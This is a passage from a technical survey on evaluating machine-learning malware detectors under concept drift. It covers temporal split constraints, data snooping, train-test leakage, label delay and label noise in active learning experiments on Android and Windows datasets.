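$$|\mathrm{err}_{t+1}(h) - \mathrm{err}_t(h)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_t, P_{t+1})$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t(h)$ is its error rate in month $t$ and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two months' distributions give to any event. A misclassification by $h$ is one such event, which is why the bound holds. It is less reassuring than it looks. If the distributions differ by 0.02, the error rate can rise by only two percentage points. But when 10% of apps are malware, those two points can all be missed malware, which takes recall from 80% to 60%.

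A strategy also cannot tell from the labels it requests how far the distribution has moved. Suppose the same five apps get the same scores in two scenarios, but the app scored 0.02 is goodware in one and malware in the other. Uncertainty sampling labels the same two uncertain apps in both scenarios, gets the same answers and trains the same new classifier, which must be wrong about the 0.02 app in one of them. A distance-based strategy can avoid this problem if the app's features are also unusual. If the features have stayed the same and only their relationship to the labels has changed, a strategy has to label some apps whose scores and features don't stand out.

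## How wrong time splits inflate results

Researchers can't prove which query strategy will work on next month's malware, so they test strategies by replaying past data. In a replay, all the apps and labels are available from the start, including those from months the classifier is not supposed to have seen yet. If some of this later information reaches the classifier early, its scores will be too high. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints for such experiments, two on dates and one on the share of malware.

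### The three constraints

Let $Tr$ be the training set, $Ts$ the test set and $\mathrm{time}(s)$ the date of an app $s$. Every training app must be older than every test app:

$$\mathrm{time}(s_i) < \mathrm{time}(s_j) \quad \forall s_i \in Tr,\ \forall s_j \in Ts$$

Earlier work on Android malware had already called for training only on samples that predate the test samples. A classifier trained on a single 2016 sample of a malware family may recognise many others from that year, but a classifier deployed in 2015 would not have had that sample. Some datasets lack the dates needed to check for this error. Ceschin and colleagues point out that the original Drebin dataset does not record when its malware was found, so every experiment on it is exposed to the error.

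Within the test set, malware and goodware must also come from the same dates. Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test set into slots, such as months, and require

$$t_k^{\min} \le \mathrm{time}(s) \le t_k^{\max} \quad \text{for every app } s \text{ in slot } k$$

Taken literally, this is true of any set of apps, because the two bounds are defined as the earliest and latest dates in the slot, but the accompanying explanation makes the meaning clear. If all the malware in a dataset dates from 2012 and all the goodware from 2015, any app that calls a system function introduced in 2014 must be goodware. The classifier learns to tell old apps from new ones, which raises its score on a test set with the same mismatch.

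Differences between app stores can inflate results, as differences in dates can. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps, taken from Chinese stores in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. Drebin's recall was 0.964 with the Chinese malware and 0.846 with the Google Play malware. In the dataset with Chinese malware, the address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the classifier was partly recognising the store.

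The last constraint is that the share of malware in the test set, $\delta$, should be close to the estimated share in the real world, $\hat\sigma$:

$$\delta \simeq \hat\sigma$$

Pendlebury and colleagues estimate that $\hat\sigma$, the share of Android apps that are malware, is 10%, and the test set should match it. A program that flags every app as malware has an F1 of 0.18 on a test set that is 10% malware but 0.95 on one that is 90% malware, because its recall is always 1 and its precision equals the malware share. The constraint doesn't apply to the training set, where engineers may choose whatever share works best.

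The right value of $\hat\sigma$ depends on the kind of file. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) uses a published test set in which half of the files are malicious. Its planned second analysis uses more realistic shares, including about one malicious file to 55 benign ones. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 0.99 on the balanced set and 0.59 at one to 55.

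### What happens when an experiment breaks them

Pendlebury and colleagues tested the constraints on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 12,735 were malware. They compared Drebin with MaMaDroid, a detector that models how an app's API calls follow one another and classifies the result with a random forest. In every row of this table, 10% of the apps are malware in both training and testing:

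| Experiment | F1, Drebin | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Date order (training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016) | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Ten-fold cross-validation shuffles the data, divides them into ten parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. It is standard in machine learning and was widespread in malware research. With malware, it almost guarantees that the classifier has trained on at least one sample of every family in the test set.

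The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 comes partly from losing knowledge of the future and partly from having less training data, since cross-validation trains on nine tenths of all the apps, at least twice as many as 2014 supplies. The 0.91 badly overestimates performance after deployment, but cross-validation can reasonably be used to estimate how well the classifier would perform if the data stopped changing. Pendlebury and colleagues accept it for that purpose, provided that the test apps still have matching dates and a realistic share of malware.

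A high share of malware in the data can hide the problem completely. With the data split in date order, raising the share to 90% in both training and testing increased MaMaDroid's F1 from 0.32 to 0.96 and Drebin's from 0.58 to 0.94. A classifier that flagged every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

These errors also change which classifier looks best. Of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues examined, MaMaDroid had the highest published F1, up to 0.99, but that result came from cross-validation on data with 86% malware. When the data was in date order and had 10% malware, MaMaDroid came last, behind Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

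Kan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. When they split the apps by date instead of using cross-validation, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.47 for Drebin and from 0.84 to 0.36 for DeepDrebin. The date split put Drebin clearly ahead of DeepDrebin, which cross-validation had made look about equal. DeepDrebin had been ahead over the shorter test period of the original experiment, so even with a correct split, a ranking may not hold beyond the period tested.

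In the larger experiment, taking malware and goodware from different periods lowered Drebin's F1 to 0.30, from 0.47 with the correct setup, although the same error had raised it in the smaller dataset. A classifier that relies on the age of apps probably scores higher when the test set has the same mismatch as the training set, and lower when the mismatch is different. A wrong split therefore makes a score unreliable and usually, but not always, too high.

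New malware families are only part of the reason cross-validation overstates classifiers' accuracy. *AndroTruth* (2025) tested malware family classifiers using the same families in training and testing. Accuracy was still far lower when the data was split by date than when it was split randomly. One classifier, AndMFC, identified the right family for only 11.5% of the later samples when the split was at 2020, and 29.9% when it was at 2022.

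### A correct month of active learning

Pendlebury and colleagues wrote the constraints for a single split between training and testing. Active learning makes a new split every month, and this month's test apps supply next month's training data. Let $U_t$ be all the apps of month $t$, $L_t$ the labelled apps available when the month begins, and $h_t$ the classifier trained on $L_t$. In these terms, the monthly loop described earlier has to run as follows:

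1. The classifier $h_t$ predicts a label for every app in $U_t$, and the program saves the predictions.
2. The program compares the saved predictions with the stored labels for all of $U_t$ and records the month's score, which never changes afterwards.
3. The query strategy ranks the apps in $U_t$ without access to their labels and picks a set $Q_t$ within the labelling budget.
4. The program reveals the labels of $Q_t$, and only those, and adds them to the training set: $L_{t+1} = L_t \cup \{(x,y) : x \in Q_t\}$.
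5. Engineers train $h_{t+1}$ on $L_{t+1}$ and move on to month $t+1$, where the new classifier has its first test.

Step 2 uses the labels for the whole month, which no real company would have. This is harmless as long as no later step depends on the result. Pendlebury and colleagues insist that every method treat the test labels as unknown, even though the experimenter has them.

The rule about dates now has to hold every month, and it applies to more than the training apps. Features, scaling factors, decision thresholds and training settings all help determine $h_t$, so they must also come from data older than $U_t$. Labels have dates too, which complicates the rule further, as the next section explains.

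### One month, four sets of results

Suppose a month brings 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier misses 40 malicious apps and flags 20 harmless ones, so it makes 60 errors. Uncertainty sampling then picks 50 apps for the analysts, and 20 of them turn out to be misclassified (10 missed malicious apps and 10 false alarms). Of the other 30, 10 are malware and 20 are goodware. Depending on how the experimenter counts, the month looks like this:

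| Way of counting | Errors / apps | Error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own predictions | 60 / 1,000 | 6.0% | 0.67 |
| Queried apps dropped | 40 / 950 | 4.2% | 0.71 |
| Scored after retraining on the 50 labels | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.78 |
| Analysts' corrections credited | 40 / 1,000 | 4.0% | 0.78 |

The classifier's performance this month was 6.0%. The queried apps belong in this month's test set, even though they are about to become training data, because the classifier predicted them before it trained on them. Dropping them removes 5% of the apps and a third of the errors. It also lowers the share of malware from the 10% that the experimenter chose to 8.4%.

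This mistake is particularly bad in a comparison of query strategies. A random batch of 50 apps would contain three errors on average, and dropping it would leave 57 errors in 950 apps, which is still 6.0%. Uncertainty sampling would therefore appear to beat random selection by 1.8 percentage points in a month when both used the same classifier and neither had retrained it. The apparent advantage grows with the budget as long as uncertainty sampling keeps finding errors at a high rate. Each strategy is also scored on a different test set.

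The third row assumes that the retrained classifier gets all 50 labelled apps right and changes none of its other predictions. Its 4.0% shows that the classifier can memorize 50 labels. If the month contains near-copies of the labelled apps, the retrained classifier will probably get those right too, which would improve the score further. The classifier is retrained to do well on apps that arrive later, and neither result measures that.

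The fourth row has the same figures but supports a different claim. If a company holds back its verdict on the 50 apps until an analyst has looked at them, its customers experience 40 errors instead of 60. It is then fair to count the corrections, as long as the result describes the classifier and the analysts together. But if the company let the apps through at the start of the month, a correction four weeks later doesn't undo the harm.

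Every method in the comparison must get the same credit for errors corrected by review, including a classifier that never retrains. With 50 random reviews a month, that classifier would have 57 errors instead of 60. With 50 reviews chosen by uncertainty, it would have 40. The 17-error difference measures how well the uncertainty strategy finds current errors. Only the following month's uncorrected score can show whether the strategy's labels improve the next classifier.

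Experimenters also drop apps for reasons unrelated to queries. In *Dos and Don'ts*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn against removing samples with uncertain labels from the test data, because a deployed classifier has to judge those too. They use the term "selective snooping" for cleaning a dataset with information that would not be available in practice, such as by leaving out apps that too few antivirus scanners detect. By this standard, Pendlebury and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote *Dos and Don'ts*, snoop selectively when they leave out apps flagged by one to three scanners. Their F1 of 0.58 may therefore still be somewhat optimistic.

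### Leaks that happen before the month begins

A replay can run all five steps in the right order and still leak information if the experimenter made earlier choices with access to the whole dataset. Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found some form of data snooping (using information that would not be available in practice) in 73% of them. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that it was easy to avoid.

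The most familiar case is tuning on the test months. A researcher who tries 20 settings and reports the best one is partly selecting for luck. If all 20 were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would overstate true performance by about 1.9 points. That is as large as many published differences between query strategies. The method with the most settings gains the most from this kind of tuning. Chen and colleagues' candidate settings allow 768 combinations for their own method and seven for the linear classifier that was usually its strongest competitor.

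They avoided the leak by keeping separate months for tuning. The first classifier trained on apps from 2012, the months from January to June 2013 served to choose the settings, and the test began in July 2013. They also show why the tuning months should come after the training data, instead of being a random part of them. This table gives the F1 of two settings for each of two classifiers. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and $C$ controls how heavily the training of a linear classifier penalises mistakes:

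| Setting | Random splits of 2012 | Active learning, January to June 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 100 trees | 99.67% | 88.62% |
| Boosted trees, 60 trees | 99.52% | 89.54% |
| Linear classifier, $C = 1$ | 96.27% | 87.90% |
| Linear classifier, $C = 0.1$ | 95.78% | 89.97% |

For both classifiers, the setting that scores better on random splits does worse in the following months. The gaps are small and cover only six months, but the direction makes sense, because a simpler model fits the old data slightly less closely and depends less on details that are about to change.

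Decision thresholds and when to stop training are settings too. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers detecting attacks from records of system activity, warns against choosing among saved versions of a model by their results in the test period. It also describes detectors that set their alarm threshold from the distribution of all test scores, which a deployed detector can't do because it has to classify earlier events before later ones occur.

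Feature selection can also leak future information, though less obviously. A Drebin-style vector relies on a fixed list of features, which someone has to choose. Kan and colleagues started with over two million features and kept the 10,000 with the largest weights in a classifier trained on 2014 alone. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,159 features that varied enough among the apps of 2012. If they had used the labels of all seven years, they would have kept the features that would remain useful, which nobody could have known in 2012.

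A feature list drawn up from all years can leak future information into an active learning experiment, even if no labels were used to build it. When an analyst labels an app with a new API call and the classifier retrains, it can learn a weight for that call only because the list has included it from the start. For a linear classifier trained only once, the list may do no harm, since a feature that never occurs in the training data usually gets a weight of zero. A fair alternative is to draw up a new list each month from the apps seen so far. Chen and colleagues leave this to future work and keep one list throughout, as most experiments do.

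A feature list chosen without test-period data still loses information. *More Is Never Less* (2026) reports that a list of 10,000 features keeps a median of 28% of an app's features in the training year and 27% in the test period. Two apps that differ only in the omitted features get the same vector.

Scaling can leak future data into the query strategy. Suppose a strategy adds an app's uncertainty to its distance from the training data, and divides the distance by the largest one observed to make the two comparable. App A has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a distance of 2, and app B has an uncertainty of 0.2 and a distance of 4. If the largest distance so far is 4, A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.2, so an analyst labels B. If the program instead takes the maximum over the whole dataset, and an unusual app from three years later has a distance of 20, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so the analyst labels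 A because of an app from the future. A monthly loop can use the largest distance within the current month, because all of that month's apps have arrived by the time the strategy ranks them. Word-frequency weights and neural network embeddings can leak future data in the same way if they are computed over the entire dataset before it is split, which Arp, Quiring and colleagues often saw researchers do.

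### When the test apps are copies of training apps

An experiment can split its data correctly by date and still test a classifier on feature vectors that also appear in its training data. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, call a test app leaked if its feature vector is identical to that of at least one training app. Different files can have identical vectors because developers reuse code, malware authors release many versions of one program, and a short feature list leaves out some of the remaining differences. Liu and colleagues distinguish this leakage from training on apps newer than the test apps, which is always a design mistake, because copies of old apps also turn up in real deployments.

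A re-examination of the experiments of Chen and colleagues, whose code and data were public, showed that about 10% to 40% of the test apps were leaked in the dataset for 2013 to 2018. In the newer AndroZoo dataset, with test months from July 2020 to December 2021, about 10% to 30% were leaked. Larger labelling budgets led to more leakage because they put more apps into the training set.

Each query strategy labels different apps, so each produces its own set of leaked ones. To keep the comparison fair, Liu and colleagues removed an app from the test set of every method if it was leaked for any of them. They changed only the scoring. The strategies still chose from all the apps of the month, and the classifiers trained as before. On the AndroZoo dataset, the average F1 of Chen and colleagues' method and of the best earlier method changed as follows:

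| Labels per month | All test apps: new method | All test apps: best earlier | Lead | Leaked apps removed: new method | Leaked apps removed: best earlier | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.3% | 63.4% | 15.9 | 56.8% | 54.3% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 79.5% | 68.3% | 11.1 | 64.9% | 59.2% | 5.7 |
| 200 | 79.4% | 70.2% | 9.1 | 68.1% | 61.8% | 6.3 |
| 400 | 84.2% | 76.8% | 7.4 | 73.7% | 69.6% | 4.2 |

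The new method still performs best at every budget, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the original finding holds. But with 50 labels a month, most of the method's lead disappears, and its false negative rate rises from 30% to 56%. Removing apps can also change the proportion of malware, which affects F1, so Liu and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy, which does not depend on that proportion. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of goodware classified correctly. With 50 labels a month, the lead in balanced accuracy shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.9. Removal makes less difference on the older dataset, where the lead in F1 with 200 labels a month goes from 3.7 points to 3.5.

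In an experiment of their own, Liu and colleagues found that removing leaked apps from the test sets changed which model did better. They compared a random forest with a neural network that works on a graph of each app's possible execution paths. They used Google Play apps from 2018 to 2021 in eight overlapping periods, always testing on later apps than they trained on. Since the network doesn't use feature vectors, they also counted a test app as leaked if its embedding was almost identical to that of a training app. Often more than half of the test apps were leaked. The random forest had the higher F1 in all eight periods on the full test sets, but the neural network had the higher F1 in seven of the eight after the leaked apps were removed. In the sixth period, for example, the random forest's F1 fell from 85.9% to 25.1%, while the network's fell from 71.8% to 66.1%.

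The size of this reversal is doubtful because some of the figures are inconsistent. In the fifth period, the random forest missed 13.5% of 480 malicious apps, or 65. The percentages after the removal imply that it missed 85 of the 131 malicious apps that were left. A classifier cannot miss more apps in part of a test set than in the whole set, so the two results probably come from different training runs or thresholds.

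Copies within the test set make one decision count many times, which is a separate problem from memorization. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors*, removed near-duplicates from a balanced dataset, which eliminated almost half of the malware but a much smaller share of the goodware. Most detectors scored lower on the filtered test set, presumably because the common, repeated malware was easier to detect.

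### Are recurring apps a flaw in the test?

A deployed classifier has to judge every app, including copies of old ones. If a third of next month's apps repeat earlier ones, a test set without the repeats doesn't represent the apps the classifier will receive. This is a good reason to keep the score on the full test set as the main result.

Liu and colleagues reply that nobody needs machine learning to recognise known malware, because signatures (stored patterns that identify known malicious files) do it more efficiently. They consider the result without leaked apps more meaningful because a classifier is useful for the apps that signatures miss. To test this argument, they built a detector that first looks for matching apps in the training data and takes a majority vote of their labels. It uses the classifier only if it finds no match. With this lookup, the neural network beat the random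 forest on the full test sets as well. The neural network is therefore the better choice for a company that already has a good lookup, as the result without leaked apps indicated, but a company that runs the classifier alone should still prefer the random forest.

An ordinary signature that matches one exact file would miss a different file with the same feature vector, so such a signature couldn't do everything that Liu and colleagues call memorising. If two apps share a vector but need different labels, like the earlier torch and messaging apps, the lookup's majority vote is wrong for one of them.

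Removing the leaked apps also causes a problem when comparing query strategies. Chen and colleagues' method sent the ransomware family Mecor to the analysts in June 2014, and uncertainty sampling did not. If some of the Mecor samples in July had the same feature vectors as those labelled in June, they would count as leaked for Chen and colleagues' method, and Liu and colleagues' rule would remove them from the test set of both methods. Chen and colleagues' method would then get no credit for stopping the attack, and uncertainty sampling would no longer be penalised for missing it. The fact that a signature could catch these samples isn't enough reason to remove them, because an analyst had to label a Mecor sample before anyone could write the signature, and the query strategy selected that sample for labelling.

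A fairer test would give each strategy a lookup built from the labels it requested, and score the lookup and classifier together on all the month's apps. Uncertainty sampling would still miss the copies of Mecor in July, and the new method would catch them even if its classifier had learned nothing general about ransomware. Separate scores for the apps without a match in the lookup would show whether the classifier had learned anything general.

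## When labels arrive and how far they can be trusted

A replay can put every app in the right month and still train on labels that nobody had at the time. If an app appears in March and most antivirus scanners recognise it only in May, a classifier trained at the end of March should not learn from the May verdict. Training labels, like training samples, must be older than the test samples. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) named this requirement temporal label consistency in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*.

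Let $a_i$ be the day on which sample $i$ appears, and $y_i(t)$ its label as known on day $t$. A classifier trained on day $t$ may use

$$\{(x_i,\, y_i(t)) : a_i < t\}$$

Most replays use $y_i(T)$ instead, where $T$ is the day the researcher collected the labels, often years later. $y_i(T)$ is the better choice for scoring, because the predictions have already been made and it can't affect them. An experiment therefore needs separate labels for training and scoring. Because $y_i(t)$ can change, the monthly loop also has to correct old training labels when it adds new ones.

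A label dates from the scan, which may have happened long before the download. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) uses 25 million VirusTotal reports, one per file, which researchers downloaded between December 2015 and May 2016. Some of the scans dated from 2006, because VirusTotal doesn't rescan a file when someone looks it up. If a file was new when it was last scanned, its verdict has probably not settled, even if the report was downloaded much later.

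### How much mature labels inflate a score

Miller and colleagues measured the effect on 1.1 million Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. VirusTotal scans a file each time someone submits it, so its records show how the scanners classified the file on each of those dates. Eight months after the collection ended, the researchers requested new scans of all files with fewer than ten detections. They gave the final label "malware" to files that at least four of 32 selected scanners flagged, and scored every version of the experiment against these final labels.

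The classifier was a linear one (logistic regression). In the versions that kept samples in date order, it trained on everything up to a given week, classified the next week's files and then retrained. No analysts took part. The versions differed in their training data and labels:

| Training samples | Training labels | Recall at 0.5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parts of the data (cross-validation) | Final | 92% | 92% |
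| Earlier samples only | Final | 91% | 92% |
| Earlier samples only | Final, released 1 week after a file appears | – | 84% |
| Earlier samples only | Final, released 4 weeks after a file appears | – | 80% |
| Earlier samples only | Scans available at the time | 72% | 76% |

Putting the samples in date order lowered recall by about one point, and putting the labels in date order as well lowered it by another 19. Ordering the samples alone caused a much larger drop in Pendlebury and colleagues' experiment, probably because they trained their classifier once and then tested it on two years of new apps, whereas this one was never more than a week old. Active learning also retrains the classifier often, so the dates of its labels may matter more than splitting the samples correctly by date.

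Some malware is hard to recognise at first but easy once somebody has identified one copy. Final labels give the classifier that first identification, so it doesn't have to recognise the first copy itself. In the data, 6,873 malicious files had no detections when they first appeared. Among files with several scans, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scan, and only 0.25% lost that many. Most errors in early labels are therefore malware labelled as goodware.

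The results in the rows with delays of one and four weeks are optimistic because scanners can take much longer to recognise a file. Miller and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what more frequent scanning could achieve.

### One app from March to June

Suppose engineers train a new classifier on the last day of each month, for use in the following month. One malicious app then has this history:

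| Date | Event | First classifier that may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | The app appears, and one scanner flags it | April |
| 31 March | The query strategy picks the app | – |
| 3 April | An analyst identifies it as malware | May |
| 8 May | Twelve scanners flag it, and the verdict stays stable | June |

Only one scanner may have flagged the app by the time the April classifier is trained. Under Miller and colleagues' threshold of four detections, the app would enter training as goodware, while Pendlebury and colleagues' rule would exclude it as borderline. The analyst's label arrives in time to train the May classifier. Anyone without an analyst has to wait for the June classifier.

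A typical replay looks up an app's stored label, "malware", on 31 March and uses it to train the April classifier. That is correct only if an analyst could have examined the app and answered on the same day. If the answer had come three days later, the label would have had to wait for the May classifier, unless the engineers postponed training or retrained in the middle of April.

### Why stored verdicts flatter active learning

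Analysts can label samples within hours or days, but only a few of them. Antivirus verdicts cover nearly all samples but may take weeks to settle. Miller and colleagues' system uses both. It adds files to the training set as malware if the scanners flag them or the current classifier gives them a very high score. Reviewers examine some of the remaining files, and the system adds the unreviewed ones as goodware.

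With 80 reviews a day, recall at a 0.5% false positive rate rose from 72% to 89%, close to the 91% reached when every training file had its final label. Ten reviews a day gave 77%. But the reviewers were simulated and gave the final labels as their answers, and those labels came from scans at least eight months after a file appeared. The 17-point gain therefore depends on reviewers being able to work out within a week what the antivirus industry would eventually conclude. When the simulated reviewers recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of goodware, recall was 82%. Miller and colleagues left a comparison with real reviewers to future work.

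The assumption helps some query strategies more than others. Suppose strategy A spends 20 of its 50 labels on a new malware family that no scanner recognises yet, and strategy B spends two. In a replay with stored verdicts, A gets 20 correct malware labels. If the labels came from that month's antivirus scans, A would get 20 wrong goodware labels, which would teach the classifier to let the family through, while B would get only two. The better a strategy is at finding new malware, the more it gains from the use of later verdicts. A's advantage is real if skilled analysts do the labelling, but it can become a disadvantage if the labels come from VirusTotal lookups.

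The best strategy also depends on what happens to samples that nobody reviews. Miller and colleagues' system treats them as goodware, so a review changes the training set only if the reviewer labels the sample as malware. The system therefore sends reviewers the samples with the highest malware scores among those not yet labelled as malware. At a 0.1% FPR and 80 reviews a day, recall was 17 points lower with uncertainty sampling than with the full system, which also used the automatic relabelling and gave reviewers' answers extra weight.

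### What delay does to a classifier

Ceschin and colleagues simulated delay by replaying AndroZoo apps as a stream and releasing each label $N$ days after its app. Their classifier was an adaptive random forest, which updates its trees as labels arrive. One version also used ADWIN, a drift detector that compares the averages in older and newer parts of a sliding window. With instant labels, the detector helped a lot. With a one-day delay, the version with the detector did worse overall than the one without it, and its precision fell to half its original value. They explain that by the time the detector responds, the classifier is learning an outdated concept.

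A day is a short time for malware to change, so such a large fall is surprising. One possible explanation is that apps arriving together resemble each other, so an instant label for one app reveals the likely label of the next. A monthly loop can't benefit in this way, because its predictions never use labels from the same month. The result is therefore a reason for caution about stream experiments with instant labels, but we can't use it to estimate how much a one-day delay would harm a classifier that retrains monthly.

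In *ActDroid*, Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues (2024) tested a longer delay on 62,000 malicious and 62,000 harmless Android apps from the end of 2018 to April 2021. For harmless apps, they knew both the release date and the date of the VirusTotal report that supplied the label, and the average gap was 40 days. Release dates for malware were missing, so they assumed that each malicious app had come out 40 days before its report. The malware delays therefore lack the variation that real delays would have.

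They compared three ways of training. Standard online learning updates the classifier with every app, either immediately or after the delay. ActDroid also waits for delayed labels, but trains only on apps that the classifier labelled with less than 80% confidence, and it retrains from scratch when ADWIN reports drift. Here are the accuracies for four sets of features:

| Features | Every label, instant | Every label, delayed | ActDroid, delayed | Labels ActDroid used |
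|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 92.8% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 31% |
| API calls in the code | 97.1% | 78.3% | 96.0% | 34% |
| API calls at run time, machine instructions | 95.9% | 83.2% | 95.3% | 24% |
| API calls at run time, permissions | 94.7% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 25% |

Delaying the labels changed which features looked best. API calls from the code ranked first with instant labels but nearly last with delayed ones. Permissions lost only four points, perhaps because there are few of them and they describe an app's behaviour in general terms. Each figure is for the best of five types of classifier, so two figures in the same row may come from different types.

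ActDroid's advertised saving of up to 76% of labels comes from the third row, where it used 24%. The saving is measured against standard online learning, which uses the label of every app, not against another query strategy or a random quarter of the labels. The dynamic analysis worked for about 107,000 apps, so 24% is still roughly 900 labels a month, more than twice the largest budget that Chen, Ding and Wagner tried.

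It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing labels, because ActDroid retrains after drift and the standard classifiers don't. Muzaffar and colleagues argue that retraining alone would have produced a repeated pattern of decline and recovery, which they did not see. However, in the last row ActDroid did better with a quarter of the labels, 40 days late, than standard learning did with all of them and no delay, so compensating for delay cannot explain the result. Testing a version that retrained after drift and used every label would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of choosing labels.

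Labels can also be delayed because there are too few analysts. Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, object that many active learning experiments assume unlimited, immediate labels. They replayed the Drebin apps in 250 periods of 500 apps, with a labelling queue, and measured exposure, which counts a malicious app once for each period in which the classifier misses it. When the queue could process only half of each period's apps, exposure was about the same as when every label was delayed by 51 periods.

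Botacin and Gomes suggest queueing only apps that the classifier labels with low confidence, but their results do not clearly support this. With room for 50 apps per period, queueing only those below 80% confidence produced 150% of the exposure of an unlimited queue. An average of 48 apps per period fell below that threshold, so the queue had little backlog. Queueing every app produced 139%, although most labels then arrived very late. Queueing every app may have done better because only then do the classifier's confident errors reach the analyst.

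Late labels also distort a company's view of its own classifier. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate from the labels available so far is merely out of date if the delays are unrelated to the classifier and the labels, but biased otherwise. Antivirus delays do depend on the label, because scanners first label new malware as goodware. In the month described earlier, the classifier caught 80 of 100 malicious apps and raised 9 false alarms. If the scanners have so far recognised 65 of the 80 malicious apps it caught and 5 of the 20 it missed, its recall appears to be 0.93 instead of 0.80, and its precision 0.73 instead of 0.90.

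### Verdicts that change and samples that disappear

Individual scanners often change their verdicts. *Maat* (2020) reports that for almost 85% of the apps in one dataset, at least one scanner changed its verdict between 12 and 26 April 2019, and for 23.4%, at least three did. Many of these changes don't affect the final label, because only apps with a number of detections near the threshold are at risk of a new one. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) followed a set of hand-labelled apps for six weeks in autumn 2019. Thresholds from three to six detections remained equally accurate on the harmless apps throughout. Three of ten malicious apps kept the same number of detections, one of them only because two scanners changed their verdicts in opposite directions.

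Many experiments avoid the problem by leaving such apps out. *Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from Chen, Ding and Wagner), follows Pendlebury and colleagues in dropping apps with one to three detections. This also removes apps that active learning might have selected for labelling. If 13% of apps are borderline, a month with 1,000 apps in the experiment would have had about 1,150 before filtering. If 25 of the missing 150 were among the 50 most uncertain, they would take up half of a 50-label budget. However, an app with two detections in March stays in the experiment if it has twelve by the time the researcher checks.

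Samples that a classifier is uncertain about may also be hard for people to label. Suppose analysts mislabel 5% of apps overall but 20% of those near the decision boundary. A random batch of 50 would then contain 2.5 wrong labels on average, and a batch from uncertainty sampling would contain 10. Miller and colleagues could not have detected this problem, because their simulated reviewers made errors at a rate that depended only on whether a file was malicious. But analysts can run an app and see what it is for, so the torch app and the messaging app with identical features would confuse a classifier but probably not an analyst. Only an experiment with real analysts could show how often the samples that are hard for a classifier are also hard for people.

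### Training on wrong labels

The effect of wrong labels depends on which ones are wrong. Let $p$ be the true probability that an app with given features is malware. If a random share $e$ of all labels is flipped, the probability of a malware label becomes

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Suppose an app has probability $p$ of being malware and its label is flipped at random with probability $e$. The probability of a malware label is then $(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$. For $e$ below one half, this exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p$ does, so with unlimited data random flips would leave the decision boundary in place. Antivirus errors, however, are mostly one-sided. If a share $m$ of malware is labelled goodware and all goodware is labelled correctly, the probability of a malware label is $(1-m)\,p$, which exceeds 0.5 only when $p > 1/(2(1-m))$. With $m = 0.3$, a classifier trained on unlimited data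 with these labels would flag an app only if its chance of being malware exceeded about 71%. For a new family, $m$ may be close to 1 in the first weeks, in which case the classifier learns to label the family as goodware.

Training data are limited in practice, and randomly flipped labels can do a lot of damage. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) flipped between 10% and 80% of labels and measured the area under the precision-recall curve for malware, averaged over the test months. On APIGraph, the Android data from 2012 to 2018 that Chen, Ding and Wagner also used, the area was about 0.93 without flips, 0.74 with 20% of labels flipped and 0.46 with 40%. On the Windows dataset BODMAS, it stayed at about 0.79 in all three cases.

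The share of malware in each dataset probably explains part of the difference. APIGraph is about 10% malware, so if 20% of labels flip at random, 18 of every 26 malware labels are on goodware. BODMAS is 43% malware, and the same flip rate makes only a quarter of its malware labels wrong. Random flipping therefore doesn't imitate antivirus errors on Android well, because the malware labels there are mostly right and the main problem is malware that antivirus engines miss.

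Amalapuram and colleagues also replaced the flipped labels with correct ones after 1, 3 or 11 months and retrained. With 20% of labels flipped on APIGraph, the area recovered from 0.74 to about 0.90 after each of the three delays. Correcting old labels repairs the classifier, but these figures don't measure how well it protected anyone before the correction. BODMAS has only seven test months, so labels 11 months late would have arrived after the test ended, yet the paper reports results for that delay too.

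A noise rate is hard to interpret unless the experimenter states which labels it applies to. Haque and colleagues also flipped labels on APIGraph, and report an F1 above 88% with 20% noise and about 70% with 90% noise. By the formula above, a classifier trained only on labels that are 90% wrong should learn to give the opposite answer, so an F1 of 70% suggests that training still used many correct labels. With 80% noise, Amalapuram and colleagues report an area of 0.09, which is slightly below random guessing and fits the formula better.

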